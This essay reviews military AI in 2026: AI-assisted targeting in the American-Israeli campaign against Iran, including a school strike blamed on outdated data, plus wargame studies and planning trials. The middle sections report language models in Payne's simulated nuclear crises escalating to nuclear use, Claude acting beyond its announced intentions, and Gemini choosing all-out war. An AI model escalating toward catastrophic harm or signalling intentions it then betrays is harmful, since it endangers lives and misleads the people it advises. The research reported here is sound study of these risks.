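AI had a much larger role in the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that identifies possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Anthropic's language model Claude helps planners sort and prioritise these targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the system generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo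 was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that a rival model, xAI's Grok, helped American forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). The government was using the statement to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so Stanley had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. None of these figures isolates AI's contribution, since the number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit.

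This is close to what King predicted. Lindsay classes Claude as decision support, not a weapon, and says that such systems leave the decisions to people. But when software proposes and ranks a thousand targets in a day, intelligence work is hard to separate from killing. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. Summers worries most about the policy question, which no fixed rule can answer.

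Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, estimates that the campaign's opening weeks averaged about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes for each. That left little time for checking, although the three-minute figure assumes that targets were handled one at a time. Several teams working at once would have had more time for each, and planners could have studied some of the targets before the war.

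On the first day, a strike on a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Arquilla writes that the AI was blamed for using data from before the school opened a decade ago. The school stands next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and nobody checked the old data against the latest satellite images. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so this account rests on press reports.

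If it is right, the strike illustrates both King's point about dependence on data and Hughes's point about hurried approval. Both problems predate AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied earlier American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

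### Tactical effect and political result

Arquilla argues more broadly that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help, and he blames the air force's obsession with speed. The air force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. Arquilla does not dismiss military AI, and King lists him among the writers who thought lethal autonomous weapons might be imminent.

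The political results support him. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, faster prediction had not improved judgement about what the strikes were supposed to achieve.

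But Arquilla's use of "again" weakens the case against AI. O'Connor recalls similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan, long before Maven. The war in Iran is therefore stronger evidence about the limits of bombing than about the limits of AI. A disappointing political result also doesn't rule out a revolution in military affairs, because the term refers to how armed forces fight, not whether they achieve their aims. Blitzkrieg, for example, changed how Germany fought even though Germany lost the war.

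Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that AI has not changed the American way of fighting. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, members of Ukraine's armed forces and people in the defence industry for the Carnegie Endowment. He concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran, but that most military AI systems are still narrow aids for processing data. Drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

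Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his case study. Decades of American superiority have left the military with entrenched habits, a slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. A total war against a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers, but possibly too late. Mass-producing drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Using the drones fully would require new doctrine, force structures, training and supply arrangements.

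Pentagon orders have not solved this. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon required its forces to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. It also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the advantage goes to the military that integrates a technology most broadly, not the one that fields the most advanced system first.

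These barriers explain why change is slow, but not how large it will eventually be. Lindsay himself offers a good analogy for the other side. Factories at first used electricity only to replace their steam engines. The deeper change was the assembly line, which required owners to rearrange production around electricity. In 2023 he thought commercial AI was still largely at the first stage. Maven's use in Iran looks similar, since it produced targets faster for a kind of air campaign that planners in 1991 would have recognised.

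The changes Steckler describes in doctrine, units, training and supply are a better sign of a revolution than the number of targets hit. He doubts that the United States will make these changes quickly without a threat to its existence. Ukraine already faces such a threat, so a new way of fighting may appear there first.

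## Whether machines can plan and make strategy

In her July 2021 War on the Rocks review of Payne's *I, Warbot*, Salisbury concluded that militaries should use AI "in tactics, not in strategy". She argued that machines could find tanks in satellite images and pick useful intelligence out of masses of data, but lacked a kind of creativity that strategy needed.

### Three kinds of creativity

The argument uses a classification of creativity that Payne took from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. Exploratory creativity discovers new things within an existing set of rules. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways. Transformational creativity goes beyond the rules and opens up ideas they had excluded. The navies that turned the aircraft carrier into a mobile airfield arguably showed transformational creativity.

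Salisbury grants that machines far outdo people at exploration. She argues that when a program seems to combine ideas, it is only searching a large space and finding options that people overlooked. She considers transformational creativity entirely beyond AI because a program cannot carry a skill from one task to another and works within limits set by its makers, who could not provide for every eventuality of a war.

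However, she is wrong to say that game-playing programs beat the best players at chess and Go by "brute force", probing every possible outcome. Go has more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program could probe them all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It learned to do this from human games and from playing against itself. One of its moves against Lee looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be strong. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one method to learn both chess and Go, though it had to train for each game separately.

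A mathematical result from 2026 is stronger evidence against the claim that machines cannot have truly new ideas. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction. The model obeyed the rules of mathematics, but human mathematicians do too, and few people would call them uncreative for it.

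But a proof is an unusual kind of success because a computer can check every step. Salisbury argues more convincingly that winning a game means making well-defined choices towards a fixed goal, while strategists also have to weigh ethics, emotion and unpredictable opponents. METR found that models do worse on tasks that are hard to score, which is a reason to doubt that skill at mathematics carries over to war.

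### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026) has since tested language models on strategy directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

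Every turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection:** the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast:** it predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decision:** it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at once, so each had to anticipate the other. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

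Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the 21 games (about 20) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent (about 16). No model chose any of the eight options for concession, withdrawal or surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

A game counts towards the 95 percent if an action reached 450 on Payne's scale, the value of a limited nuclear strike on a military target. But two of the options above 450 are only threats: a demand for surrender that targets major cities, and a final warning before a strategic strike. Payne notes that players made strategic threats without prior nuclear use three times, so the number of games with an actual nuclear strike may be slightly below 20. The figures also include actions that were escalated by accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of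 those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

The rules also rewarded escalation. In general, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios encouraged escalation too. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that backing down would make their allies defect. These conditions make it less surprising that no model made a concession.

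The models did show some competence in the games, tracking their opponents' behaviour and exploiting it. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt. Its forecasts were the most accurate, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000. Claude also won the most games, but it reached 450 or higher in 86 percent of them, which no government would consider a good record in real crises.

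Reliability was much worse. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, and it rarely reached the tactical threshold. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. In one of these games, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats hid preparations for a real strike, but Gemini then predicted another threat and lost.

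Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have also replaced all three. Still, a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have expected restraint and been badly wrong. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects militaries to use AI to choose targets and judge how a crisis might escalate.

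In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne adds that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, even after reminders of its effects. In the paper, he suggests they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, which would fit his 2018 argument that AI takes emotion out of strategy. Another possible explanation he offers is that the taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker among people than it seems, and no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it.

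### Where the escalation came from

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. Panda, at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, at the University of California, Berkeley, both study nuclear wargames. They hold that wargames are for studying human judgement under pressure, so games between language models produce data about language models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's response and analyse the transcripts.

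The escalation itself does not surprise them. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the published record would therefore learn from the threats but not from the private doubts.

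This is plausible but incomplete, because the three models presumably learned from much the same strategic literature yet behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about wavering allies, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini's game reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns.

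Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, and that pressure could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie present his suspicion as a hypothesis about how such training produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the game instead. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research on American nuclear weapons. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a military crisis over an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words rather than choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations.

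League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

So an order to win produced escalation where extra weapons had not. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. They do not know which difference between their early games and Payne's mattered, and there were at least two, the self-chosen goals and the freeform moves. They also cannot rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, because an objective might bring out aggressive patterns that a model learned in training. GPT-5.2's 40 quiet turns are hard to explain by the game alone, because it had a menu of moves and a territorial contest there too.

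To separate the causes, they propose a few hundred games with the same model and scenario, varying only the goals and the type of move. Repetition alone would not be enough, because a model has the same bias in every game, so they would also compare the models with human players and with mathematically optimal play. They reject Panda and Reddie's view that wargames are only for studying people, because they expect AI at least to advise decision-makers.

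League and Dawson also found a failure unrelated to aggression. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently reproducing history instead of reasoning about the situation. Such a model would advise leaders poorly in an unprecedented crisis, when they would most need advice.

Whatever its cause, the change in Red's behaviour is a warning to leaders thinking of delegating. An order to settle a dispute on one's own terms leaves out limits that a human subordinate would normally assume. Payne addresses this problem in *I, Warbot* with a rule that a military robot should understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. Salisbury explains that the machine should check back to make sure it is still doing what the commander wants.

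Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that games using language models should stay out of military planning until someone can make a safety case for them, a documented argument that others can audit. One danger is that the models' text can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin thinks the proper use of such games today is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

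### Plans for a headquarters

Most military planning is more routine than a nuclear crisis, and AI has done better at it. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 air force trial at Nellis in which software and human operators produced courses of action, the possible plans that a staff puts before a commander. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its solutions were viable and tactically valid, which means roughly that they could work with the fuel and forces available. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

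The comparison favours the software because it sets the best machine result against typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, and 97 percent was the best result, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the air force's own account. Henley does not give the other teams' scores or the number of plans. Richards and Arrington add that the vendor behind the best tool had cleaned up the data before the software received the problem, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. The organisers had to simulate the weather by hand. One officer who took part described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", which gave people a good starting point.

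In an earlier trial in the same series, software that chose weapons for targets had a more modest result. It generated 30 times as many options as people working alone but was only about as accurate, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

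The trials are still good evidence that software is competent at problems with fixed constraints. For example, a bomber either has enough fuel for a route or does not, and software can check many routes. The trials are weaker evidence that software would be reliable in war, where the data would be messier and an enemy would try to corrupt it.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes planning in which the right answer is much less clear. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, used Claude and other language models to help design a campaign, which meant deciding what the command should aim for and which risks to accept. The models were very good at turning guidance into clear, orderly plans, but the plans looked complete before anyone had decided what mattered most. Denzel had seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as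 a substitute for a decision.

US Forces Japan has to maintain military readiness, manage an alliance and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The models kept producing tidy descriptions of its mission, but each one worked only by putting one role above another. Because new drafts took almost no effort, the planners could compare where each one failed, which helped them identify the decision the commander needed to make. They concluded that no single description was adequate and advised the commander to accept three roles, each with its own missions.

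This is one practitioner's account, without scores or a comparison group. Denzel also does not distinguish between what a model can do and what it has the authority to do. He writes that algorithms cannot decide what deserves priority, but a model can rank objectives if someone asks it to. In Payne's games, Claude repeatedly put protecting its state's credibility ahead of limiting the risk of nuclear war. Denzel's better argument is that the data alone do not determine the ranking, so someone with authority has to choose one and answer for it. This is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgement.

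The Nellis trial and Denzel's experience are compatible. Together they support letting software generate and check options within limits that the commander chooses. Richards and Arrington propose a similar division of labour. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and mostly keep the part that coordinates it and answers for it. A smaller headquarters would be easier to disperse and harder to detect. They want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first, which would be a small example of the organisational change that Krepinevich's definition requires.

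They concede that a small staff might cope badly if its network were cut or it lost a section chief. It might also lack people with the experience to finish an 80 percent solution or notice where a tidy plan would fail. Denzel thinks AI should make staffs slow down where a plan needs judgement, so it may save much less time than the Nellis figures suggest.
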